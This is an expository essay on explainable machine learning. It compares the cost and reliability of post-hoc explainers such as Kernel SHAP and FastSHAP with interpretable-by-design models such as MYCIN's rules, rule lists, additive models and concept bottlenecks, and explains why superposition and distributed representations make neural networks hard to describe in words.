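Training an explainer took less time overall than running Kernel SHAP on each picture once there were more than about 1,530 pictures to explain. But an explainer works only for the model it was trained on, so a carmaker that updated its braking network would probably have to train the explainer again.

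FastSHAP doesn't seem to lose much accuracy by being fast on tabular data, where Jethani and colleagues could run Kernel SHAP long enough to get nearly exact values for comparison. On three datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to get as close to those values as FastSHAP did in one pass.

They couldn't compute true Shapley values for pictures, so they removed patches in order of importance and measured how quickly a classifier stopped recognising the picture. Recognition fell fastest when they followed FastSHAP's ranking. Kernel SHAP did worse despite taking 27 seconds a picture, probably because its default number of samples gives noisy scores for 196 patches. FastSHAP therefore picked out patches that matter, but this test can't establish whether its scores are accurate Shapley values.

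An explainer can also learn from rough estimates. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proves that random errors in the training estimates only slow training, while systematic errors teach the explainer the wrong function. For example, an estimate from a single random order would credit the radar with 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. An explainer trained on many similar stops would still settle near the correct 0.40. If the estimates were 0.05 too high on average, it would settle near 0.45, and more training data wouldn't help.

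### A predictor that comes with its explanation

Another way to save time is to build the predictor so that its last step is simple enough to serve as the explanation. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, do this for tables of data. They start from TabICLv2, a pretrained network that reads a table's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the label of a new row without further training. Their predictor, TICL³, uses this network but doesn't let it make the final prediction:

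1. Before any new case arrives, TabICLv2 produces a prediction and an internal representation for every row in the training data. The representation is a list of numbers that places similar rows close together.
2. The program fits one linear model to those predictions across the whole table.
3. When a new case arrives, the program uses its representation to find the 400 most similar rows, and gives more weight to the closest.
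4. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one made on those rows.
5. It adds the two models together and uses the result to score the new case.

Each input's contribution is its combined coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose the shared model gives closing speed a coefficient of 0.3 and the local one adds 0.2. If the car is closing at 0.8 and the average is 0.4, the contribution is (0.3 + 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.2. The contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score because the program computed the score as that sum.

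This made TICL³ less accurate than TabICLv2, by an average of 1.1 percentage points over 386 tests on four collections of datasets. It was also slower. On one collection, it took an average of 6.8 seconds to predict a whole test set, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single copy of TabICLv2. A version that compares each case with only 30 rows took 1.5 seconds.

Eisenberg and colleagues then compared the time for one prediction and its explanation, with every method explaining the same TICL³ predictor.

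| Method | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|
| TICL³'s own contributions | 27 milliseconds |
| FastSHAP | 27 milliseconds |
| LIME | 14.6 seconds |
| Kernel SHAP | 53.7 seconds |

The prediction takes almost all of the 27 milliseconds. Kernel SHAP is slow because it reruns the whole predictor. It tried 64 combinations of inputs and filled in the missing values from 32 other rows each time, for a total of 2,048 runs. At about 26 milliseconds each, those runs account for the whole 53.7 seconds. LIME ran the predictor on 500 altered inputs, which accounts for most of its time too. With a 5-millisecond model, the same Kernel SHAP settings would take about 10 seconds.

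FastSHAP and the other learned explainers also needed 41 to 105 seconds of setup for each dataset. For 50 cases, TICL³ finished in 1.35 seconds, while the fastest post-hoc alternative took 42 seconds. Neither time includes the predictor's own setup. The difference would matter much less for thousands of cases from the same table.

Eisenberg and colleagues say that the contributions don't show how the inputs affected the representation, which comparison rows the program chose, or how it arrived at the coefficients. The explanation is therefore exact only for the last step of the calculation. An input with a coefficient of zero could still have changed the prediction by changing which rows the program retrieved. A small change in the case can also bring in different rows and shift the explanation substantially.

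### Does post-hoc explanation take tens of minutes?

Swamy and colleagues list five requirements for explanations that people use to make decisions. The first is that explanations arrive in "real-time", which they define as seconds rather than tens of minutes. They claim that post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes, which would fail this requirement, but they cite no measurements to support the claim.

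The timings above don't support the claim for a single decision. The slowest was about 65 seconds, for Kernel SHAP on each larger photograph in the tests by Jethani and colleagues. Ten minutes is enough for 120,000 runs of a model that takes 5 milliseconds, but only 600 runs of one that takes a second, so the ten minutes per student that Swamy reported for online courses is quite possible with a slow model or many samples. The time also adds up over many decisions, and Kernel SHAP took seven and a half hours to explain 1,000 pictures.

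The claim is therefore plausible for some uses of LIME and Kernel SHAP, but wrong about post-hoc explanation in general. Swamy and colleagues could exclude Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, since they classify gradient methods as in-hoc. FastSHAP is harder to exclude because it is a separate explainer for a finished model, and it took 2.4 milliseconds two years before they wrote.

What counts as real time also depends on the decision. Fifteen seconds for LIME may be acceptable to a teacher reviewing a student's progress, but not to a driver, who also needs time to read the explanation. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (Saleh and Tabatabaei, 2026) uses a limit of 100 milliseconds. Its system tracks 25 of a person's joints over 100 frames and decides whether the person has fallen. The paper reports 4.8 milliseconds for the prediction and 12 to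 20 milliseconds for SHAP scores on a mid-range graphics processor.

Each sequence contains 7,500 numbers, and the reported 20 milliseconds is enough for only about four predictions one after another. The program must have processed many altered sequences at once, used a coarse approximation, or both, but Saleh and Tabatabaei don't name the SHAP estimator they used. The timing also starts only when the sequence is complete. Their method then averages each frame's scores with those of the two frames before and the two after, so a live display would also have to wait for the two later frames.

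### Checking a fast explanation

A learned explainer outputs scores without indicating how wrong they might be. Boetius and colleagues developed an algorithm that can check them by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a Shapley value and narrowing the bounds until they meet. It saves time by processing whole groups of combinations at once.

For example, suppose we want the camera's Shapley value in the first braking network, the one with two middle units. We replace withheld readings with zeros. The camera feeds only unit A, which adds the radar and camera readings and subtracts 0.5.

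- Over all the combinations of the other two readings, the camera adds at least 0 and at most 0.2 to the output. Its Shapley value must therefore lie between 0 and 0.2.
- The algorithm then splits the combinations by whether the radar is available. Without the radar, unit A stays at zero and the camera adds exactly 0, whatever the closing speed. With the radar, A rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the camera adds exactly 0.2.
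- Each group has half the total weight, so the Shapley value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Two groups replaced four combinations here. In a larger network, one group can replace billions of combinations. The algorithm finds a group's limits by passing ranges of values, instead of single numbers, through the network's layers. This technique comes from neural network verification, where researchers use it to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits.

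Boetius and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for a network that reads handwritten digits, with each image divided into 64 patches. The patches can be combined in more than 10¹⁹ ways, but the algorithm finished in 34 seconds because the output was constant across large groups of combinations. On five tables of data, it took between 18 seconds and about five minutes. On four harder tables, it couldn't compute exact values within ten minutes and with the available memory, but it found each Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds to four and a half minutes. On three others, it found no tight bounds, so the number of inputs alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

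An alternative is to run an estimator many times and measure how much its results vary, but this isn't always faster than the exact calculation. On a mushroom dataset, 100 runs of Kernel SHAP at the largest sample size that fit in memory took 346 seconds, while the exact calculation took 25. Repetition also can't reveal a trained explainer's errors, because the explainer gives the same scores every time for the same input.

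These times are fine for an engineer testing an explainer before release, but too long for checking one during a decision. A quicker check runs the model twice, once with all the inputs and once with none, to confirm that the scores add up to the right total, but incorrect scores can also add up to that total. Testing the scores against one more combination of inputs doesn't show whether they are correct either, because even the exact values for the radar and camera added up to a total that differed from their joint effect by 0.15.

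An explainer trained for hours beforehand can therefore produce an explanation in milliseconds, but that explanation is an approximation that is hard to check at the time. The risk of error is greatest for unusual inputs, because the proof by Jethani and colleagues that an ideal explainer gives exact values covers only inputs like those it was trained on. If a lorry sheds its load across the road and the training data contained nothing similar, the explainer will still produce scores in a few milliseconds, but nobody could check them before the car stopped or crashed.

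## Models whose own steps serve as the explanation

A model whose steps people can read doesn't need a second procedure to explain it. One example is MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing bloodstream infections. Doctors answered its questions at a terminal, and the program applied hand-written rules to their answers. Before answering a question, a doctor could type WHY or HOW to get an explanation.

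### An exchange with MYCIN

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and prints rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

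The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN shows the next step up, which is that the category will help identify the organism through rule 3. The doctor then types HOW 1.3 to ask about the third condition on the first list. MYCIN shows that rule 27 gave a certainty of 0.8 that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and 0.2 that it grows only without it. When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the stain, MYCIN displays "You said so" with the number of the question.

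The doctor could ask WHY to see the goal behind a question, or HOW to see the evidence for a fact. MYCIN could answer both because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and why any of those rules had failed. The doctor could also question this record in simple English, during the consultation or afterwards. MYCIN could find what had stopped the relevant rules from applying, and so explain why it had not reached a conclusion.

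### What the rules left out

A few years later, Clancey built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), he reports that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth. Its trace could show only that the rule applied because the patient was, say, seven. Clancey points out that experts sometimes break a rule in a difficult case because they know the reason for it. A doctor who doesn't know the reason for this rule can't tell when to make an exception, such as when a life-threatening infection might matter more than discoloured teeth.

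The order of MYCIN's steps had the same problem. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial, because whoever wrote the rule had a sensible reason for putting the conditions in that order. But when several rules served the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was arbitrary. Both kinds of order looked alike in the trace, so a student couldn't tell which steps reflected a diagnostic strategy and which reflected only the rules' numbering. Some conditions were misleading too. One rule applied only to alcoholics over 17, but the age condition was there only so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic.

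Adding the missing reasons is hard because each reason has further reasons behind it, and for tetracycline these soon involve the chemistry of bonding. Clancey also found that doctors often couldn't justify the rules they followed, or took a long time to give a tentative answer. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) writes that he would now call such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove the rule correct.

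MYCIN's trace was therefore completely faithful, but it showed only how the program reached its conclusion. A doctor deciding whether to follow the advice also needs to know why the rule is a good one.

### Rule lists and decision trees

Modern programs can learn rules from data instead of taking them from experts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of leaving jail or prison:

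1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. A judge can see which line applied and check it in a few seconds. For a 30-year-old with three prior offences, the model predicts no arrest, and the judge can see that a fourth prior offence would have changed the prediction.

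An algorithm called CORELS learned this list. It looks for the list with the smallest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them, and it found the best list for this data in under a minute.

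A decision tree works similarly, except that each answer determines the next question. Older methods grow trees one condition at a time and then prune them. Rudin warns that the resulting tree might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, and hardly anyone could follow a tree that large. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* describes rules for assessing children with blunt torso injuries. The researchers kept the rules to fewer than ten steps so that doctors could work through them in real time.

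Even a short tree can give a misleading reason. *No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable" models such as decision trees need explaining too. Suppose a braking car uses this tree:

- If the camera detects an obstacle, brake when the radar return is strong.
- If the camera detects nothing, brake when the radar return is strong and the closing speed is high.

The car braked when the camera had detected nothing, the radar return was strong and the closing speed was high. Those three conditions are the exact path through the decision tree, but the first made no difference, since the car would also have braked if the camera had detected something. A passenger who reads the path might think the car braked partly because the camera detected nothing.

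### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant and fᵢ is the curve for input i. When the model makes a decision, a person can read how much each input added or subtracted. These amounts look like a list of SHAP scores, but they are exact because the model computed its output as that sum. People can also inspect the curves before the model makes any decisions.

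In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this type to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned that patients with asthma were at *lower* risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have discharged the patients who most needed treatment.

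Suppose the term for asthma was −0.3. In a model of risk, the score is usually the logarithm of the odds, so this term would multiply the odds of death by e⁻⁰·³, or about 0.74. A doctor who saw "asthma: −0.3" would know exactly how asthma changed the score, but not that intensive care was the reason for the lower risk, just as MYCIN's trace left out teeth. The doctor could still realise that the term was dangerous and remove it, whereas a neural network trained on the same records could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

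Additive models can't represent inputs that reinforce each other, like the radar and camera in the earlier braking network. Caruana and colleagues added terms for selected pairs of inputs, each of which can be drawn as a small map. But 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs, so a model that used them all would be unreadable. Additive models are also harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. If the radar and camera nearly always agree, credit can shift from one curve to the other with little effect on the predictions, so neither curve reliably shows how much its sensor matters.

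### Concept bottlenecks

Rules and curves work best when each input already means something, which a single pixel of an X-ray doesn't. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the task into two stages. First, a neural network turns the image into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as bone spurs in a knee. A second, usually simpler, model then predicts the severity of the disease from those scores alone.

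A doctor can read the concept scores along with the prediction. If the score for bone spurs is 0.9 and the doctor can see that there are none, she can set the score to zero and get a new prediction immediately. The heat maps described earlier don't allow this kind of correction.

A score can carry more information than its name suggests, a weakness researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage gives bone spurs a score of 0.81 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.84 in X-rays from another, where patients tend to be sicker. A doctor would read both scores as "spurs present", but the second stage could base its prediction partly on the difference, which indicates the hospital. The explanation would then be "bone spurs", even though the prediction also depended on the hospital. Training both stages together encourages leakage because it rewards any extra information that improves the final prediction.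 Rounding every score to 0 or 1 leaves much less room for leakage, but it can reduce accuracy if the chosen concepts don't cover everything that matters.

Experts also have to spend time choosing the concepts in advance and labeling them in the training images. If the list leaves out a sign of disease, the model must either ignore that sign or encode it in another concept's score. The first stage is still an ordinary neural network, so a doctor can see that it found spurs but not how it found them.

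### Selecting inputs before predicting

The first stage of InterpretCC, a network by Swamy and colleagues, picks the inputs that the rest of the network may use. In one version, people sort the inputs into meaningful groups beforehand, and each group has its own small network, which runs only if the first stage selects that group. The number of groups needed might range from one for an easy case to several for a difficult one. The person receiving the prediction can read the names of the selected groups.

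Swamy and colleagues aim for an explanation that is accurate "with 100% certainty". However, the first stage receives all the inputs, so its choice can carry information about them. Suppose it uses them to determine whether the car should brake, then selects only the radar if it should and only the camera if it should not. The later networks could get the right answer from which sensor was selected, without using its readings. The explanation would correctly name radar as the selected group, but the radar readings would not be the reason for braking.

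The groups also have to mean something to the person reading the explanation. In a breast cancer test, they corresponded to cell nuclei, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could act on those explanations.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret.

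Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. If a simple model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one decision in ten, and users can't tell which one. Even perfect agreement wouldn't make the explanation faithful. A rule based on race might closely approximate a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both, even though the model never used race. Explanations can also leave out too much. In Rudin's heat maps for a photograph of a dog, the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

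Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure part of this problem by adding up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input and testing how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. In tests on 13 real datasets, SHAP did best when the inputs were correlated. Some popular quality measures gave a deliberately damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. The test shows how much of a model's behaviour an explanation captures overall, but a user still can't tell whether the explanation of a particular decision is a bad one.

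Rudin's other objections concern how people use the predictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Its estimate doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information, which staff enter by hand. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one.

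These are good reasons to prefer a three-rule list, but not all of them are objections to complicated models. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the judge's problem comes from secrecy. People would make just as many typing errors when entering 130 inputs into a published model.

She suggests a law forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes an opposing view, that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The two sides disagree about what to do only when the opaque model is more accurate.

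### Does accuracy suffer?

Many researchers believe that models become less interpretable as they become more accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, includes a diagram of this trade-off. Rudin criticises an earlier diagram of this kind, from the US defence research agency DARPA, because it was not based on data and its axes had no units.

She claims only that a trade-off is not *necessary*, and that it is usually small when the data are in tables with meaningful columns. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

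She also points out that the three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it with machine learning. Rudin's more relevant claim is that standard machine learning methods have not predicted reoffending noticeably better than interpretable ones.

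Recent results on tabular data mostly show that interpretable models lose little accuracy, though the loss depends on which model one chooses. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network that matched every black box tested on two datasets and fell slightly below the best ones on another. It also beat the established interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, so on the two where it only matched the black boxes, those older models must have been less accurate than the black boxes. The researchers were testing their own method, and they took some of the rival results from papers that used different training procedures.

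The local linear predictor by Eisenberg and colleagues was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the network it was built on. That is about 11 extra mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, if the average holds for the task. A bank might accept this in return for reasons it can check, but a hospital might not.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It didn't test black boxes, but it cites a study of additive models that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For predicting a number, the best methods were explainable boosting machines, a modern type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For choosing between two categories, no method was consistently best. One inaccurate decision tree therefore doesn't show that a task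 needs a black box. However, trying several methods takes time, and those that aim for very small models were significantly slower to train.

For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in accuracy, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing those gains. Koh and colleagues reported that their concept models were competitive with ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* tested a network that classifies breast masses by comparing parts of a mammogram with typical parts it has learned, and found that its explanations agreed with a radiologist's view. But both designs still use a neural network to process the image. A radiologist can read that one patch resembles another, but not how the network computes that similarity. Because only the last part of each model is readable,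 these results support a weaker claim than the results on tabular data.

Text is difficult for simple models because its meaning depends on how the words combine. An additive model with one score per word gives "the plot is good, not bad" and "the plot is bad, not good" the same total. Adding a term for each ordered pair of words would help, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million such pairs. Simple models can still do well at tasks such as sorting messages by topic, where individual words are informative. No rule list or additive model can answer open questions as a large language model does, so no interpretable alternative is equally accurate for that kind of work.

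Many researchers now combine readable steps with neural networks. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that connect neural networks with rules, logic or other symbols, and classed 45% of them as hybrids. They found that researchers evaluated these systems in so many different ways that the systems are hard to compare, and seldom tested the explanations on people.

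*Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a hybrid system in which two simulated robots look for a man's lost keys. On-screen panels show each robot's reasoning as it happens. One robot asks the man what the keys look like and where he last saw them because its plan requires that information. He can read this reason, much as MYCIN's users could. But the panels leave out the parts that use machine learning, such as how the robots move and search a space. If a robot drove past the keys, its displayed reasoning might not explain why.

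## Why distributed representations are hard to put into words

Concept bottlenecks and hybrid systems still use an ordinary neural network for part of their computation, and its units rarely match concepts that people have words for. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted two ways for a network to store concepts. In a *local* representation, each concept has its own unit. In a *distributed* representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts.

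A network with local representations would be easy to explain. If unit 12 stood for "cyclist", a program could print that word whenever the unit was active. Hinton and colleagues call such a unit a "handle", because it gives people something to attach a name to. Distributed patterns have other advantages, but they have no handle.

### What a network gains by sharing units

One advantage of distributed representations is their capacity. With local coding, twenty units that are either on or off can store twenty concepts, one for each unit. With a distributed representation, concepts are stored as patterns across the units, and twenty units have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so a network can't give every pattern an unrelated meaning, but it can still store far more than twenty concepts.

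Sharing can also make a code more precise. Suppose each unit responds to a pedestrian anywhere inside a circular zone, and the zones overlap. The set of active units changes whenever the pedestrian crosses the edge of a zone. Someone walking in a straight line crosses more edges if the zones are large, so larger zones locate the pedestrian *more* accurately. Hinton and colleagues show that accuracy is proportional to

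n × r^(k−1)

where n is the number of units, r is the radius of the zones and k is the number of quantities that the code has to pin down. Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy for a position on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 32 for something with six quantities, such as an edge with a position and orientation in space. Each active unit is vaguer than before, but the combination is more exact. This works only if few things are present at once. Several pedestrians standing close together would activate the same units, and the code couldn't separate them.

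Distributed representations also help a network generalize. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose its pattern for a chimpanzee has one part shared by all apes and one part specific to chimpanzees, and learning the fact adds 0.5 to the weight from each part. Chimpanzees now score 1 for liking onions, and gorillas score 0.5 without training on gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weight from the shared part falls, and so does the score for gorillas. In a local network, a new fact about chimpanzees would change only the chimpanzee unit.

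Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. It got 99.9% of its answers right. Removing one middle unit usually made the network slightly less reliable on several words, without making it fail completely on any one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, it made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of a different word. The network is therefore robust, but nobody can identify a single unit as the one for "cat".

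### Three features in two units

Suppose a car's vision network has to record three features, a horse, a tram and a snowplough, but has only two units to do it with. It gives each feature a direction, which is a pair of values for the two units:

- horse: (1, 0)
- tram: (−0.5, 0.87)
- snowplough: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions point as far apart as possible, at angles of 120 degrees. If several features are present, the network adds their directions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. It then sets negative totals to zero, which is called clipping.

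| What is in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for horse, tram, snowplough | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Horse at half strength | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Horse and tram | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A horse by itself reads back perfectly once clipping removes the −0.5s, which are interference caused by the overlapping directions. When a horse and a tram appear together, both read back at half their true strength.

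Unit 1 is at 0.5 for a horse at half strength, perhaps because a hedge hides most of it, and also for a horse in full view beside a tram. An engineer who looked only at unit 1 couldn't tell these cases apart. Unit 2 distinguishes them because it is at 0 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, so the two units together have a clear meaning here. But when all three features are present, they cancel out and the activations are the same as for an empty road, so no method of explanation could recover the horse from those two numbers.

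### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress features into fewer units and then recover them. They call it *superposition* when a layer stores more features than it has units. Whether superposition happens depends largely on how often the features occur.

Comparing two designs for the vision network shows why. The first is the shared one above, and the second gives the horse and the tram a unit each and ignores snowploughs. If each feature is either fully present or absent, the squared errors in the shared design's three readings add up to 0 when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are. In the second design, they add up to 1 whenever there is a snowplough.

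If each feature independently appears in 1% of pictures, the average error is 0.00015 for the shared design and 0.01 for the design that ignores snowploughs, about 66 times as much. If each feature appears in half the pictures, the averages are 0.56 and 0.5, so ignoring snowploughs is slightly better. Without clipping, the −0.5s would count as errors even when only one feature is present, and the shared design would be worse at 1% as well, with an average error of about 0.015.

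Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when networks learned the directions during training. They trained two-unit networks on five features of differing importance. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same model with equally important features, also describes an intermediate state in which the stored features overlap but the network still leaves others out. An explanation can't include a feature that the network never stored, even if that feature was relevant.

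Large networks have much more room. A space with n dimensions has only n directions that are all exactly at right angles, but the number that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If we measure the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, and allow overlaps of up to c, a standard argument about random directions guarantees room for at least

e^(n × c² / 4)

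of them. With 4,096 units, a common width for a mid-sized language model, and overlaps of up to 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions, all at least 84 degrees apart. With overlaps of up to 0.2, it is more than 10¹⁷.

However, interference adds up when many features are present. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many units are needed to limit it. If k features can be present at once and their total interference must stay below ε, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/k. By the formula above, a million features with ten present and interference below 0.5 would fit in about 22,000 units. With twenty present, they would need about 88,000, because the number of units grows with the square of k. Garg and colleagues prove that nearly this much growth is unavoidable if the next layer reads each feature with a weighted sum. With a more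 complicated reading procedure, doubling the number of features present only about doubles the number of units needed. A layer could therefore contain information that no weighted sum of its units recovers cleanly.

This shows that superposition is possible and often useful. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks. Superposition in real networks would explain their observation that a single unit in a large language model seldom corresponds to one clear feature.

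### What makes the state hard to describe

A linear regression for house prices consists of numbers, but it can be put into words, such as "each extra square metre adds 3,000 euros". So the fact that a network's internal state also consists of numbers is a weak reason to think it can't be put into words.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, show how to turn activations into evidence for statements. Using a network that reads handwritten digits, they record a unit's activation on each of 1,024 test images. They first treat the images as equally likely, then multiply each image's weight by e to the power of the unit's activation on that image. The unit's strength as a reason for "this is a 3" is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of a 3 have changed. In one example, the strength is 2.36, which means the odds grew about 112-fold. If one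 image in ten shows a 3, the odds go from 9 to 1 against to about 12 to 1 in favour.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested these readings by changing the network. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units in a late layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, the network then always gave a wrong answer. Making it choose a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. So the numbers can be translated, but a full translation of one unit would be very long, because each unit has a strength for all ten digits and for any other statement that is true of some of the images.

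This many-to-many relation between units and concepts is a better reason, but mixing alone doesn't make a network unreadable. Suppose unit A is lorry + rain and unit B is lorry − rain. Both units mix the two concepts, but (A + B)/2 gives the lorry exactly and (A − B)/2 gives the rain. The engineer only has to read combinations of units instead of single ones. Rabiza similarly argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that individual units often make poor parts for an explanation and that researchers should look for larger ones. Mixing becomes a serious problem in superposition, where there are more concepts than units and no combination separates all of them perfectly.

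Some units do have a role that people can describe. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. A heat map could have highlighted the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers studying the network's insides found units that responded to both pictures and writing, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

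A unit's effect can also depend on other units' activity. Hinton and colleagues use a tiny language whose strings begin with w or l, continue with i or e, and end with g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" are words. The letter w appears in one word and three non-words, and so do l, i and e, so none of these letters alone is evidence either way. But "w followed by i, ending in g" identifies a word with certainty. That combination is easy to put into words, but a large layer has too many combinations to describe this way, since 4,096 units form more than eight million pairs, and some effects may depend on three or more units.

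Superposition adds meaningless connections between features. In the two-unit example, a horse lowers the reading for a tram by 0.5, although the network has learned no relation between horses and trams. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such connections as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model. An explanation of one decision can ignore most of them because few features are present, but an explanation of the whole network must separate them from the connections it learned because they were useful.

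A feature may also have no name. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. People can invent names for such features. Radiologists call a certain kind of hazy patch on a lung scan "ground-glass opacity", and new doctors learn the term from examples. A missing name is therefore a temporary problem for researchers, who can study the feature and teach others to recognise it, but a harder one for someone who has to understand an explanation today.

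The remaining reason is that a sentence holds far less information than a layer. A layer of 4,096 units, with 16 bits for each activation, holds 65,536 bits. A sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 holds at most 266 bits, or 0.4% as much. A short sentence was still enough to explain the small braking network's decision, because removing the radar return alone changed it. Now suppose that 300 features each add 0.01 to a score of 3, and the car brakes above 2.5. Removing any three features would not change the decision. A sentence naming three of them would be true, but it would account for only 1% of the score, as would a sentence naming any other three. How much a sentence leaves out therefore varies from one decision to the next, depending on how many features determined each one.

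### Symbols or something finer

Psychologists and philosophers argued about a similar question in the 1980s, when the study of the mind through neural networks was called connectionism. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, Paul Smolensky (1988) argued that a network's exact laws apply to the activations of its units, which are finer-grained than everyday concepts. He held that a description in terms of concepts and rules only approximates the network's behavior, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

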